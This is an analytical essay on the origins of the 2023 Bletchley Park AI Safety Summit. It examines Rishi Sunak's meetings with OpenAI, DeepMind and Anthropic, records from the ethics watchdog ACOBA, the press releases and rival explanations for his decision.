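| 13 February | Sunak and OpenAI | Uses of AI in public services, with a demonstration of a multimodal language model |
| 24 April | Sunak and DeepMind | Opportunities and risks of frontier AI, and Britain's role in developing it |
| 26 April | Donelan and DeepMind | AI |
| 27 April | Donelan and Anthropic | AI |
| 10 May | Smith, the AI minister Viscount Camrose, and Geoffrey Hinton | AI |
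| 18 May | Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister, and Hinton | AI risks |
| 24 May | Sunak, DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI | Risks and opportunities of frontier AI |
| 26 May | Sunak, Alphabet and Google | Britain's strengths in technology, the white paper and guardrails, and Google's investments |
| 1 June | Smith, Camrose and a group of AI companies | AI |
| 14 June | Smith and Amodei | AI |

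OpenAI met Sunak in February, before the other labs did. The multimodal model he saw was probably GPT-4, which handles both images and text and which OpenAI released a month later. The meeting's recorded purpose had nothing to do with danger. The demonstration could still have made him nervous, but there is no evidence of how he reacted.

DeepMind's meeting on 24 April looks more important than the May meeting to the theory that the labs gave Sunak the idea for Bletchley. It took place the day the government announced the Taskforce's budget, and it is the first meeting on Sunak's lists that officially dealt with the risks of frontier AI. The New Statesman (2026) reported that Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. The magazine gave no date and the official list doesn't name DeepMind's representative, so it's only a guess that this was the same meeting. If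 it was, Hassabis had a chance to make his case a month before the more famous meeting, with no rival executives present.

It is not entirely clear who met Sunak on 24 April 2023. In 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vetted the jobs that former ministers and senior officials wanted to take, published a letter about his post at Microsoft. The letter, *Business Appointment Application* (2025), includes a list of his contacts supplied by the Cabinet Office, which shows OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all meeting him on 24 April. If the list is right, either the joint meeting took place a month earlier than 24 May or there were two meetings.

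The April entry is probably a clerical mistake. The same list has only OpenAI at the May roundtable, so somebody may have attached May's guests to April's entry. Sunak's own list, published in 2023, has only DeepMind in April. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on his job at Anthropic records that, apart from any encounters at large events, he met the company only once, at a roundtable he dated to May. Donelan did meet Anthropic three days after the April meeting, so its representatives may well have been in London that week, but this doesn't outweigh the other records.

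The entries for Hinton matter because he no longer worked for a lab. He does not appear on Sunak's list, but he had talked to at least three ministers within three weeks of leaving Google, all before the Downing Street meeting. Ministers were hearing about the risks from the field's best-known scientist at about the same time as from the companies.

The lists are incomplete. Smith attended the meeting of 24 May, but her entries leave it out, presumably because Downing Street had recorded it. The lists also omit talks between lab staff and civil servants, and most conversations with government advisers such as Matt Clifford, who was helping to set up the Taskforce. Two days before the Downing Street meeting, Smith discussed AI with Entrepreneur First, an investment company that Clifford co-founded.

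### Pichai and the smaller companies

On 26 May Sunak met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Hassabis's boss, at a government campus in Darlington, in the north-east of England. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023), they discussed the right balance between guardrails and innovation, and "possible opportunities for industry and international collaboration" on safe AI, and agreed to stay in touch. The official account again does not mention a summit.

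Churchill (2023) went further in *Sunak and Google plot way to keep an eye on AI*, a shorter version of the Daily Mail story about MPs who wanted an annual summit. He reported that Sunak and Pichai had met to discuss an international agency to police AI, and that Sunak believed the white paper was already out of date. Sunak had defended the white paper in the joint statement two days earlier, but he could still have thought it outdated, since prime ministers often defend a policy in public while planning to change it. Churchill also wrote that Sunak and the AI bosses had acknowledged that the technology carried "existential risks" without effective new regulation, whereas the joint statement only lists existential threats among the subjects they discussed. Because Churchill slightly overstated that text, his report about the agency also needs some caution.

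Smith held a roundtable with a different part of the industry on 1 June. The UK Government's *Technology Secretary holds roundtable with leading AI innovators* names 16 companies, including Stability AI, Hugging Face, Palantir and the self-driving car firm Wayve. None of the three frontier labs was there. The discussion covered access to open datasets, money for small firms to grow, and proportionate regulation that would protect innovation. These were ordinary business requests, and most would have fitted into the white paper.

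The group also discussed where Britain should play a greater role, including "global leadership in AI governance and regulation", and Smith told them that the window for action was narrow. So the government was raising its international ambitions with companies that had little to do with the frontier labs, not just repeating what Altman, Hassabis and Amodei wanted to hear. The published account doesn't mention a summit, though Sunak announced one within about a week. Smith later oversaw the first preparations for it, according to PoliticsHome's *Former Tech Secretary Hopes AI Safety Summit Sparks "National Conversation" On Regulation*. She may not have known about it on 1 June, or she may have known and not mentioned it, as Sunak perhaps did in the joint statement. Clifford was also at this meeting.

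### Sunak as a witness

Sunak knows better than anyone what he asked the lab leaders and why he wanted a summit, but he later acquired a direct tie to one of the three labs he had hosted in 2023 and an indirect tie to another. In October 2025 ACOBA published its advice on two part-time jobs for him, as a senior adviser to Anthropic and to Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI.

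There is no evidence that either job was a reward. ACOBA found nothing to suggest that Sunak had made decisions in office in the hope of working for Anthropic, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decisions he had made that were specific to the company. He told the committee that Anthropic contacted him after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition, and that he would give his pay from both Anthropic and Microsoft to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife set up. ACOBA reached the same conclusion about his motives in the Microsoft case, though it noted in both letters that some of his policies might be seen as benefiting the company concerned.

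Sunak gets the main credit for Bletchley in both letters. The Cabinet Office told ACOBA that he was "the main driving force" for the summit. This confirms that the push came from him and not from the technology department, but it doesn't show where he got the idea. He could have been the driving force whether he thought of the summit himself or Hassabis convinced him in April. The committee was also checking for conflicts of interest rather than writing a history, and it relied heavily on what Sunak, the companies and the Cabinet Office told it.

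It isn't obvious which way Sunak's job at Anthropic would bias his memories. The company might like being credited with alerting a prime minister to the danger, but it might dislike any suggestion that it had lobbied him. His pride is a clearer source of bias, since he will want the summit to have been his own idea, and would have wanted that without the job. His 2023 statements, made before he had any tie to the labs, are better evidence than anything he has said since, though they are less dramatic because they describe the meeting in terms of guardrails and regulation.

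He may not be free to tell everything, either. ACOBA barred him from lobbying the British government for two years after he left office, a period that ended in July 2026. It also said he must not use privileged information from his time as a minister to benefit himself or his employers, and it set no end date on that condition.

Sunak's chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, also attended the meeting, and he too later went to Anthropic. He applied for an advertised job in its external affairs team, which ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) cleared him to take that June. He told the committee that he attended the meeting as an observer, did not speak, and did not talk to anyone from Anthropic afterwards. Six people are publicly known to have been there: Sunak, Smith, Booth-Smith and the three chief executives. At least five of them have led, worked for or advised a frontier lab.

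Notes taken at the time would be more valuable than any of their recollections. No minutes of the meeting appear to be public, and the government has resisted releasing such records before. When Russell Scott asked for information about Sunak's meeting with the oil company BP in January 2023, an official named Howard replied that the public interest "strongly favours" withholding it, partly because it was closely connected to "live" policy. That argument should be weaker for a meeting held under a previous government, although AI policy is about as live now as it was in 2023.

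## When and how was the decision to hold a summit taken?

No public minute, letter or speech shows Sunak deciding to hold a summit. The evidence consists of official statements, newspaper reports citing unnamed sources, and the recollections of an adviser who joined the project late. Sunak made the decision no later than 7 June 2023, when the government announced the plan. The earliest possible date is much harder to establish but matters more, because the lab leaders could only have influenced the decision before he made it.

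Some of the steps from the Downing Street meeting to the choice of venue are much better attested than others:

| Date in 2023 | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Sunak meets Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | Documented, but only TIME reports that he was already planning a summit |
| 26 May | Sunak is pressing allies for an international agreement on AI | Guardian report |
| 31 May | Government sources think a new international organisation is unrealistic, but want Britain to coordinate | Guardian report, unnamed sources |
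| By 7 June | Sunak decides to hold a summit | Inference from the announcement |
| By 7 June | Hassabis, Amodei and American officials know about the plan | Inference from texts that officials prepared in advance |
| 7 June | The government announces a summit for the autumn | Documented |
| 8 June | The United States promises to attend | Documented |
| 12 June | Sunak presents the plan at London Tech Week | Documented |
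| 10 August | The government names Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black as Sunak's representatives for the summit | Documented |
| 24 August | The government announces the venue and the dates | Documented |

### The last two weeks of May

Sunak was talking to other governments about AI before the three lab leaders met him together on the evening of 24 May. On 18 May he told reporters at the G7 summit in Japan that the member countries would coordinate their AI regulations. He had also discussed AI at a Council of Europe summit earlier that week, according to Bloomberg's *Sunak Strikes Cautious Tone on AI in Call for G-7 Regulation* (2023). So the 24 May meeting did not give him the idea of working with other countries on AI regulation, though the labs' earlier meetings with him might have.

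It wasn't yet clear what Sunak wanted other countries to do. On 26 May the Guardian reported that he was pressing allies for an international agreement. He could have pursued one through an existing body such as the G7, proposed a new agency like the one Altman and his colleagues had described on 22 May, or called a meeting of his own. On 31 May the Guardian's government sources ruled out the agency as unrealistic, but they still wanted Britain to coordinate the international response.

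A prime minister can call a summit by sending out invitations, but an international agency takes longer because governments have to negotiate its powers, fund it and accept its inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency, Sam Altman's model for an AI agency, opened in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it.

If Sunak wanted an agreement, wanted Britain to coordinate it and didn't believe in a new organisation, he had few options besides a summit. He may have chosen one by elimination in the last days of May, after the Downing Street meeting, without anyone lobbying him for it. Or he may have already settled on a summit, possibly before that meeting, and his staff were preparing journalists for the news, as governments often do before a foreign trip. The Guardian's reports fit both explanations.

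### The press release of 7 June

The UK government announced the summit in a press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. Countries, technology companies and researchers would meet in Britain that autumn to agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI. Officials did not give a venue or date, according to *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023), a Reuters report in the Inquirer.

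The timing of the announcement probably had more to do with Sunak's trip to Washington that week to see President Biden than with the lab leaders' visit. Officials announced the summit alongside other news for the trip. They also announced a 25% increase in Marshall scholarships, which send young Americans to British universities, and said that the American software company Palantir had picked Britain as its European headquarters for AI. Whenever Sunak had decided on a summit that spring, this was a natural week to announce it. That weakens the most obvious reason for crediting the lab leaders, which is that the announcement came only two weeks after their visit.

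Officials did say something about what had influenced Sunak. Near the top of the release, they cited the extinction statement, describing it as a warning from "dozens of leading experts" the week before. Further down, they wrote that he had recently discussed AI with businesspeople and world leaders. They mentioned the G7 first, describing all its members as "united in their ambition" to take a shared approach. They then mentioned the Downing Street meeting, in the same sentence as a roundtable that the technology secretary had held with other AI companies. The summit would build on discussions at the G7, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum.

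This order is poor evidence of which influence mattered most. The extinction statement was recent and famous, so a competent press officer would have put it near the top, and heads of government are usually listed before company executives. The three lab leaders also count twice, because they had all signed the statement. By calling the signatories experts, officials gave the warning scientific authority and avoided mentioning that some of them ran the labs.

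Eight days after the extinction statement came out, the government publicly cited it in the release as a reason for holding a summit. Officials also included the Downing Street meeting as part of the background, but they presented it as one of several conversations and did not write that anyone in any of them had asked for a summit.

The release also includes endorsements from five company executives. Hassabis welcomed international cooperation and promised to help make the summit a success. Amodei commended Sunak for "bringing the world together to find answers". Neither man claimed credit for the idea, but neither would have been likely to in a government press release, even if it had been his. Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK said AI would need the sort of multilateral agreement Sunak was proposing. Marc Warner, who ran the London AI company Faculty, said Britain was well placed to provide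 technological leadership and bring countries together. Alex Karp of Palantir praised London's software engineers and didn't mention the summit.

Altman is missing from this list. Officials named OpenAI as one of the labs Sunak had met and mentioned its new London office and its partnership with Faculty, but they quoted nobody who worked there. If Altman had talked Sunak into a summit, it would be slightly odd for him to be the only one of the three without a quotation. He had just argued for an agency, so he may have been less enthusiastic about a meeting. The omission is weak evidence, though, because he may equally have been too busy to approve a quotation in time, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, did provide one.

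The two quotations from lab leaders are more useful as evidence of timing. Hassabis and Amodei, or their staff, must have known about the summit before the release went out in order to comment on it, and companies usually need a few days to approve such comments. At least two of the labs therefore knew about the plan slightly before 7 June.

### American support

Sunak needed the United States, home to most of the frontier companies.

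Sunak got American support at once. On 8 June the two governments issued an economic agreement, *The Atlantic Declaration* (Biden administration, 2023), in which the United States welcomed the summit and promised to attend "at a high level". The summit takes up two sentences of a long document that also covers critical minerals, data transfers and nuclear power. Officials normally settle the wording of such a text before the leaders meet, so the Americans must have known of the plan in advance. The date when Sunak's staff first told them isn't public.

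In person at the White House that afternoon, Biden was warmer but less precise. In *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, Biden (2023) said he was looking to Britain to lead the effort that autumn by putting together "a group of nations" to work out how to deal with AI. He said there was no country in which he had greater faith to find a way through. Biden was likely to be generous with Sunak standing next to him, but the promise to attend was made in writing.

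The AI executives' warnings seem to have helped the summit by making President Biden receptive to it. Just before he mentioned Britain's role, Biden recalled inviting the leaders of the AI industry, about 13 by his count, to a meeting. He said these "very architects" of the technology were very worried about it getting out of hand. He later spoke again of industry leaders who feared that a machine might begin to think for itself. His remarks are evidence about his own support for the summit, but not about why Sunak proposed it.

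Sunak gave his own reasons at the same news conference. A journalist from the American broadcaster PBS brought up the extinction statement and asked why regulating AI should go any better than the world's efforts on climate change. Sunak mentioned his conversation with Biden at the G7 and both governments' meetings with AI companies. He said that change was happening faster than people had expected, and that the letter had "kind of reminded us" of the need to work urgently.

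Taken literally, "reminded" suggests that the extinction statement added urgency to a worry Sunak already had. That fits his remarks at the G7, 12 days before the statement came out. But the word may understate the statement's influence, because politicians don't like to admit that an open letter changed their minds, and he was trying to reassure the public at the time.

Sunak also replied that countries already came together at COP, the annual United Nations climate conference, and should bring the same urgency to AI. Four days later he compared the summit to COP.

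### The agency that Britain did not propose

The idea of a new agency persisted for a while after the Guardian's sources had dismissed it. *Sunak Meets with Biden*, a note by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, describes a three-part "grand plan" that Sunak would present during his visit: host a summit in London, propose a global watchdog similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and seek an international AI research body under CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

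Diana Villiers Negroponte, who wrote the note, gave no source for this plan. Downing Street may have told different people different things, or may still have been undecided. Or she may have picked up ideas circulating in Washington, where Altman had argued for an agency in May. The two governments proposed neither the watchdog nor the research body. In the Atlantic Declaration they listed international bodies already working on AI, including the OECD, the United Nations, the Council of Europe and the G7, and agreed on "the need to go further". The summit was the only new international event on AI governance they mentioned.

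On 12 June, at London Tech Week, Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023), a Press Association report, took this to mean that he was offering Britain as a possible home for a global regulator. He had also told broadcasters in America that Britain was well placed to help develop a "global architecture for regulation".

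Both phrases suggest an institution but do not commit Sunak to creating one. In the speech, which the UK government published, he set out a strategy in three parts: safety research in Britain, cooperation abroad, and AI in public services. The summit was the only specific proposal under cooperation abroad, and he compared it to COP, a recurring conference. He may have hoped that a regulator would eventually follow, or he may have just wanted publicity.

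Britain didn't propose an agency, though it never formally rejected one. The omission counts against the idea that Sunak was following Altman's advice, although Altman could have seen a summit as a step towards an agency, since he had only said that one would be needed "eventually".

The government probably chose a summit partly for speed. On 8 November, a week after Bletchley, Matt Clifford told MPs at the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) hearing that the government took part in the United Nations' work on AI but worried about relying on it, because such processes "traditionally take a long time". He was explaining how the government had planned for the next summit. A new agency would have taken even longer.

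### The appointments and the venue

Two months after the announcement, the summit still had no final date. On 10 August the government appointed Clifford and Jonathan Black as Sunak's representatives for it. *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), a note published the same day by the law firm Akin, reported that the guest list wasn't final either, and that many people doubted the summit would happen on time. It was also unclear who in the government was in charge, what the summit was meant to produce and whether China could attend.

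Clifford was the entrepreneur who had been advising ministers on the Taskforce. Black was a civil servant on leave for a fellowship at Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government. UKTN (2023) reported that Donelan, back as technology secretary, said their experience made them perfectly placed to prepare the talks. They were to act as "sherpas", officials who negotiate on a leader's behalf before a summit. Clifford told MPs that both had been "hauled in from outside".

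These appointments came too late to explain the decision. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he had arrived in the technology department ten weeks earlier, which would have been around the end of August, almost three months after the plan for a summit became public. He had advised Sunak before then, however, and could have suggested a summit in the spring without having a job connected to it.

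On 24 August the UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* gave the venue and the dates. The government then had about ten weeks left to prepare. Ministers chose Bletchley for its history. Alan Turing, Jack Good and Donald Michie had all worked there during the war, and Good and Michie later wrote about AI.

This sequence looks like a quick decision from the top rather than a project officials had developed over several months. Sunak announced the summit before the government had found people to run it, a date or a venue. That fits the Cabinet Office's later description of him as the main driving force. It also makes it unlikely that anyone had planned the event in much detail by 24 May, whatever Sunak told his guests.

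Some of the apparent confusion may just have been secrecy. Clifford later said in ChinaTalk's interview *Matt Clifford* that the government had decided early on to invite China, although outsiders were still asking about it in August. But the summit's aims seem to have been modest at first. Clifford told MPs that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda.

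### Clifford's account of the reasons

Clifford's account to the MPs is the fullest explanation of Sunak's reasons by anyone who worked on the summit. He said the prime minister decided "in the summer" to hold it, and that the argument for doing so depended on what the labs would release in 2024.

OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, reportedly at a cost of about $60 million. Clifford expected OpenAI and its competitors to release models in 2024 that had taken 10 to 100 times as much investment, or roughly $600 million to $6 billion each. More investment had tended to produce more capable models, and the existing ones had already surprised their developers. Most of the new models would be available to almost anyone, including people who wanted to use them to do harm. According to Clifford, Sunak saw 2023 as "the calm before the storm" and wanted governments to meet before the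 new models were released.

Worry about models due in 2024, rather than about AI in general, would explain why Britain brought people together in 2023 instead of waiting for the G7 or the United Nations. It would also explain why Sunak named a season before he had a date, a venue or anyone to run the event. The June statements explain neither decision. In the ChinaTalk interview, Clifford attributed much of what Britain did in 2023 to Sunak's belief that time to act was limited and that Britain was small and nimble enough to use it.

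There are reasons to be cautious about Clifford's account, though. Sunak made the decision before Clifford worked on the summit, and Clifford was speaking as Sunak's representative a week after it had gone well. Clifford had also made the same argument himself shortly before Bletchley, in *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, an article for the parliamentary magazine The House. He may have attributed his own reasoning to Sunak, or persuaded Sunak of it earlier in the year.

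Sunak did not make this argument in public when he launched the plan. In the press release, at the White House and at London Tech Week, he talked about the speed of progress and the warnings from AI's pioneers, but not about models due in 2024. He may have thought the point too technical for those occasions. Still, the evidence from the time supports a general sense of urgency better than it supports Clifford's specific reason for it.

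If Clifford was right, the labs may have influenced Sunak largely without lobbying him. They knew better than anyone how much they planned to spend on their next models. When Sunak met them in the spring, they could have made the case for an early summit without mentioning one, just by telling him what they were building. There is no record that they did so, and Clifford called the cost of GPT-4 a rumour, so an adviser who followed the industry could have told Sunak much the same thing. But Clifford did say in the ChinaTalk interview that having DeepMind in London had been very significant, partly because it gave British politicians access to Hassabis and his team.

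Clifford's phrase "in the summer" does not help to date the decision. Read strictly, it would put the decision in the first week of June, after the extinction statement and the Downing Street meeting. But he used the phrase loosely throughout the hearing, including for the months when he was preparing the summit, so he could easily have meant late May.

### Who thought of it first?

No participant appears to have said publicly who first suggested a summit, or when. Sunak presented the plan as his own, and Clifford also described it as Sunak's. Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street, may know more. His official UK government biography, *Henry De Zoete*, credits him with leading Britain's AI strategy in 2023 and 2024, including the Bletchley summit. But it doesn't give the month he started, and he may have led work on a summit that someone else suggested.

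The plan can be shown to have existed by 7 June 2023. It must be a few days older, because Hassabis and Amodei had to approve their quotations and the two governments had to agree on the wording of the Atlantic Declaration. The Wilson Center's note may slightly predate the press release, since Negroponte wrote it after Sunak arrived in Washington on 6 June but before Sunak presented his proposals. If so, news of the summit was already spreading before the press release.

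Only TIME's account dates the plan to as early as 24 May. Churchill reported on 27 May that Conservative MPs were pressing Sunak to host an annual summit. This is weak evidence against the earlier date, since the MPs may not have known what he was planning.

A more exact date for Sunak's decision could help show what prompted it. If he decided in the six days after the Downing Street meeting, the meeting is a much more likely cause than the extinction statement, which was not yet public. If he decided in June, both came before the decision, and even knowing the exact day would not show which one prompted it.

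## What else could explain the decision, and which explanation fits best?

If the date of Sunak's decision can't show what prompted it, the next best approach is to list the possible causes and compare each with the facts. There are four serious candidates:

- The lab leaders persuaded him.
- He and his staff wanted a role for Britain after Brexit, along with investment and a legacy.
- Advisers and MPs already had the idea, and he took it from them.
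- So many people were alarmed about AI that spring that some such meeting was likely anyway.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Sunak could have become alarmed about AI from reading the newspapers, taken the idea of a summit from an adviser and liked it because it suited Britain. But the explanations differ on who deserves the credit, and a few of their predictions differ too.

### The lab leaders persuaded him

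The labs had unusually good access to Sunak. He met OpenAI in February 2023, DeepMind in April, and all three labs in May. They also seem to have been warning his government about danger for longer than the official lists of meetings suggest. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) describes how Henry de Zoete, the adviser who later led the work on the summit, went to see Simon Case, then head of the civil service, soon after arriving in Downing Street. De Zoete told him that senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic had just admitted at the White House that they couldn't fully explain how their models behaved or say how dangerous the models might be. De Zoete arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing.

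According to Dunn, Altman also met Sunak in early 2023 and played him a convincing deepfake of Sunak's voice. This was probably the meeting of 13 February, which was officially about AI in public services. If Dunn is right, then three months before the Downing Street meeting Sunak had an unsettling demonstration of how AI could be used against him personally.

The most direct support for this explanation is one sentence in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025). They write that the three lab leaders discussed the severity of existential risk with Sunak that May, "arguing that the UK could lead an international AI governance summit". They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and cite a 2024 Politico article for the claim. The claim goes further than the joint statement, which doesn't mention a summit,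 and TIME's account, in which Sunak brought up the idea.

The two stories may not conflict. If Sunak told three chief executives that he was planning a summit, they would probably have replied that Britain was well placed to lead one, and someone summarising the conversation later could fairly write that they had argued for it. But the sentence could also mean that they gave him the idea, which would be a much larger contribution than encouraging a plan he already had.

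The labs had reasons to encourage him. DeepMind already had its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic had just opened offices there. Sunak's government had also recently decided against new AI laws, so a summit it hosted was less threatening to the labs than the European Union's AI Act, which was nearly finished.

Nearly everything the labs are known to have told the government was about danger, and that alone does not explain why Sunak chose a summit. A frightened prime minister might also pass a law, fund research or leave the matter to the Americans. The only evidence that a lab leader steered Sunak towards a summit is the sentence in Ritchie and colleagues' history.

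### A role for Britain, and a legacy for Sunak

British governments had been looking for a role in AI for years. Theresa May's government promised in 2017 that Britain would "lead the world in safe and ethical use of data and artificial intelligence". Boris Johnson asked the United Nations in 2019 whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", and called Britain a global leader in responsible technology. But Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the AI companies, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight.

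Dunn argues that Sunak had no choice but to make Britain a convener, because Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and the country had no foundation models of its own. "No choice" is too strong, since Sunak could have paid for a British model, as some of the government's advisers wanted, or legislated, although a summit was cheaper than building a model and quicker than passing a law.

Brexit made the role more attractive. When it announced the summit, the UK government said that leaving the EU allowed Britain to act "more quickly and agilely" on AI. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, wrote in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (2023) that offering a flexible alternative to a "rules-bound EU" was exactly what post-Brexit Britain would want to do, but that the country would have less practical influence from outside the bloc.

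The government also had an economic reason to host the summit. Parts of its 7 June press release read like a pitch to investors. The release ranks Britain third in the world for AI and says the sector contributed £3.7 billion to the economy and employed 50,000 people. Five days later, at London Tech Week, Sunak said Britain had to act quickly to remain one of the world's tech capitals, according to the UK government's text of the speech. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) reported that observers considered the summit an attempt to regain lost influence and "a blatant economic calculation".

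Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at Bristol, made the cynical case within days of the announcement, in an article that the media law blog Inforrm republished. He thought Sunak wanted to shape global standards to suit British companies that were trying to catch up with American and Chinese ones, and that the existential threat was a pretext. He noted that the United States and the EU had just set up three joint expert groups on AI, and that it was unclear what Britain would add. His argument about motives is reasonable, but he supported it by wrongly claiming that experts agreed the risk of extinction was close to zero, when Hinton and Bengio had signed the extinction statement the week before.

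Sunak may also have had personal and political motives. He was very unpopular and had to hold an election by January 2025. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill (2023) suggested that he might have seen AI as his best chance of a lasting legacy and a welcome distraction from problems at home. That could explain why he rushed into an international summit before his government had worked out its own rules. After the summit, Gill thought he might also have been thinking about his next job, as some people expected him to look for one in Silicon Valley. Sunak did later become an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, but few politicians would organise an intergovernmental conference to get a job, and he could have found work in technology without one.

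Gill also thought people should take Sunak at his word that the subject mattered to him, because a summit on AI was unlikely to win votes. Sunak's later behaviour gives this some support. *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026) describes him building a tool to summarise 20 episodes of his favourite podcasts. He told Elliott that a prime minister can push only a handful of personal priorities through the system and that AI should be one of three. He wished he had talked to the country about it more. A former adviser quoted in The Spectator's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026) said, "He cares about it and he knows about it". AI companies now pay Sunak, and former advisers tend to be loyal, so none of this is strong evidence about 2023. Sunak could also have both cared about AI and wanted credit for dealing with it.

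The bigger problem is that the search for a role doesn't explain the timing. Britain also wanted influence over AI in 2018 and 2019, and Johnson wanted attention at least as much as Sunak did, but neither May nor Johnson held an AI summit. The search for a role can explain why Sunak liked the idea, but something else must have changed by 2023.

### Westminster already had the idea

In April 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of Parliament, recommended that the government hold a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019. Governments, companies, academics and civil society would take part "on as equal a footing as possible". The committee had warned that Britain must choose a realistic role in AI or become a passive observer, and hosting a summit was one such role.

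That June, the UK government answered the recommendation with two paragraphs about the new bodies it was creating and a package of up to £950 million for the AI industry. It did not say whether it would hold a summit.

The Lords had proposed the summit's place and format five years early, but with a different subject. They wanted a common framework for the ethical development and use of AI. They thought fears of superintelligent machines were "out of kilter with reality" and that the real risks were far more mundane.

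By the spring of 2023, MPs were asking for something similar. In late April, the Labour MP Darren Jones wrote to ministers about bringing countries together on the safe testing of advanced AI. On 27 May, the Daily Mail reported that Conservative MPs were pressing Sunak to host an annual international summit, to put Britain "at the forefront" of the response to AI.

Churchill did not name these MPs, and none of them appears to have come forward since. A few Conservatives are plausible candidates, but only because they were interested in the subject:

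- Damian Collins cited the pause letter in a Commons debate on data protection. He wanted companies to have to prove that their systems were safe, which called for a law and not a summit.
- Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the defence committee, wanted strict international rules for AI like those for nuclear power.
- Alicia Kearns, who chaired the foreign affairs committee, wanted Britain to seek global standards.

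On 8 June, a day after the announcement, Ellwood and Kearns urged Sunak to invite China to the summit (Devlin, 2023, *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak*). Their comments don't show that either of them had asked for a summit in May.

Advisers had better opportunities than backbench MPs to put an idea in front of the prime minister. De Zoete and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a policy adviser in the technology department, have the best claims to having done so. When Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024, he wrote that he had spent two years "creating the AI Safety Institute, AI Safety Summit, AI Research Resource, and more", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*. Matt Clifford responded that few people deserved more credit for the state's progress on AI, and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, offered similar praise.

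If Rajkumar's two years are about right, he joined the government around August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. He could therefore have suggested a summit before any of the lab leaders' recorded meetings with Sunak. But "creating" is ambiguous, because an official who organised a summit on the prime minister's instructions could also truthfully say he had created it.

De Zoete's arrival is harder to date. Dunn puts it in 2022, while the UK government's biography lists him as the prime minister's AI adviser from 2023. He had been a non-executive member of the Cabinet Office's board since 2020, so he may have been advising people in Downing Street before he had the title. Dunn may also have been imprecise about dates. He places a meeting between Hinton and the minister Alex Burghart "shortly after" ChatGPT's launch, but if he meant the one on the official list, it took place almost six months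 later.

De Zoete also had links to one of the labs. Dunn reports that de Zoete had worked with Altman in Silicon Valley, and de Zoete's biography mentions that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, invested in his company. If de Zoete suggested the summit, the idea could reasonably be credited to either Westminster or the labs whose warnings he had passed on.

Devlin reported that Clifford publicly warned in early June, the week of the announcement, that AI could become powerful enough to "kill many humans" within two years. He too would be an awkward source now, because he joined Anthropic in 2026 as managing director of international affairs, according to openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*. At least three people from the British side of this story have now gone to work for Anthropic, including Sunak and his former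 chief of staff.

Policy papers only partly explain the decision. The AI Council called for a British AI model and a place to test models in its papers of December 2022 and April 2023, and the government said in its March 2023 white paper that Britain should lead the global conversation. These papers made British leadership a familiar aim, but their proposals did not imply a summit. The Tony Blair Institute's better-known *A New National Purpose: AI Promises a World-Leading Future of Britain*, which the AI Now Institute, an American research group, later cited, appeared in mid-June, after the summit was announced and too late to influence the decision.

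Someone in Westminster had the idea of an AI summit before Sunak announced one, but nobody has shown that Sunak got it from them.

### Everyone was alarmed

ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by early 2023, two months after its release. This impressed Sunak, who still brought it up in 2026, telling Elliott that the internet had taken seven years to reach the same number. Any government would have found it hard to ignore a technology that so many voters had tried.

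Warnings about AI are another possible explanation. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the European Parliament who was helping to steer the EU's AI Act through it, thought the March pause letter had prompted Sunak to act. ITPro Today quoted him as saying that before the letter, everyone in Britain was "asleep at the wheel, from the Parliament all the way to the executive".

Tudorache exaggerated, since the Lords committee was already paying attention in 2018 and the government's 2021 AI strategy proposed some work on catastrophic risks, though only in a section at the end. But he had a point about Parliament. Dunn describes how James Phillips, a Downing Street scientist, tried to warn a group of MPs in 2021 that the makers of AI models could build their own politics into them, and was asked "What's AI?"

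Tudorache is more convincing about when Sunak became worried than about why. The white paper came out a week after the date on the letter and showed no sign of panic, but governments take months to write such documents. Jeremy Hunt was still talking about winning the race in April. Sunak's first recorded meeting about the risks of frontier AI was on 24 April, about a month after the letter, and in June his government appointed Hogarth, who had signed the letter, to lead the Taskforce. All of this fits Tudorache's view, but it also fits several others, since ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the labs' own warnings arrived at about the same time. Tudorache also had an interest in the matter, because he had spent years on a law that Sunak's government was presenting as too rigid.

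If the pause letter did move Sunak, the lab leaders deserve little credit, because Altman and Hassabis had refused to support it.

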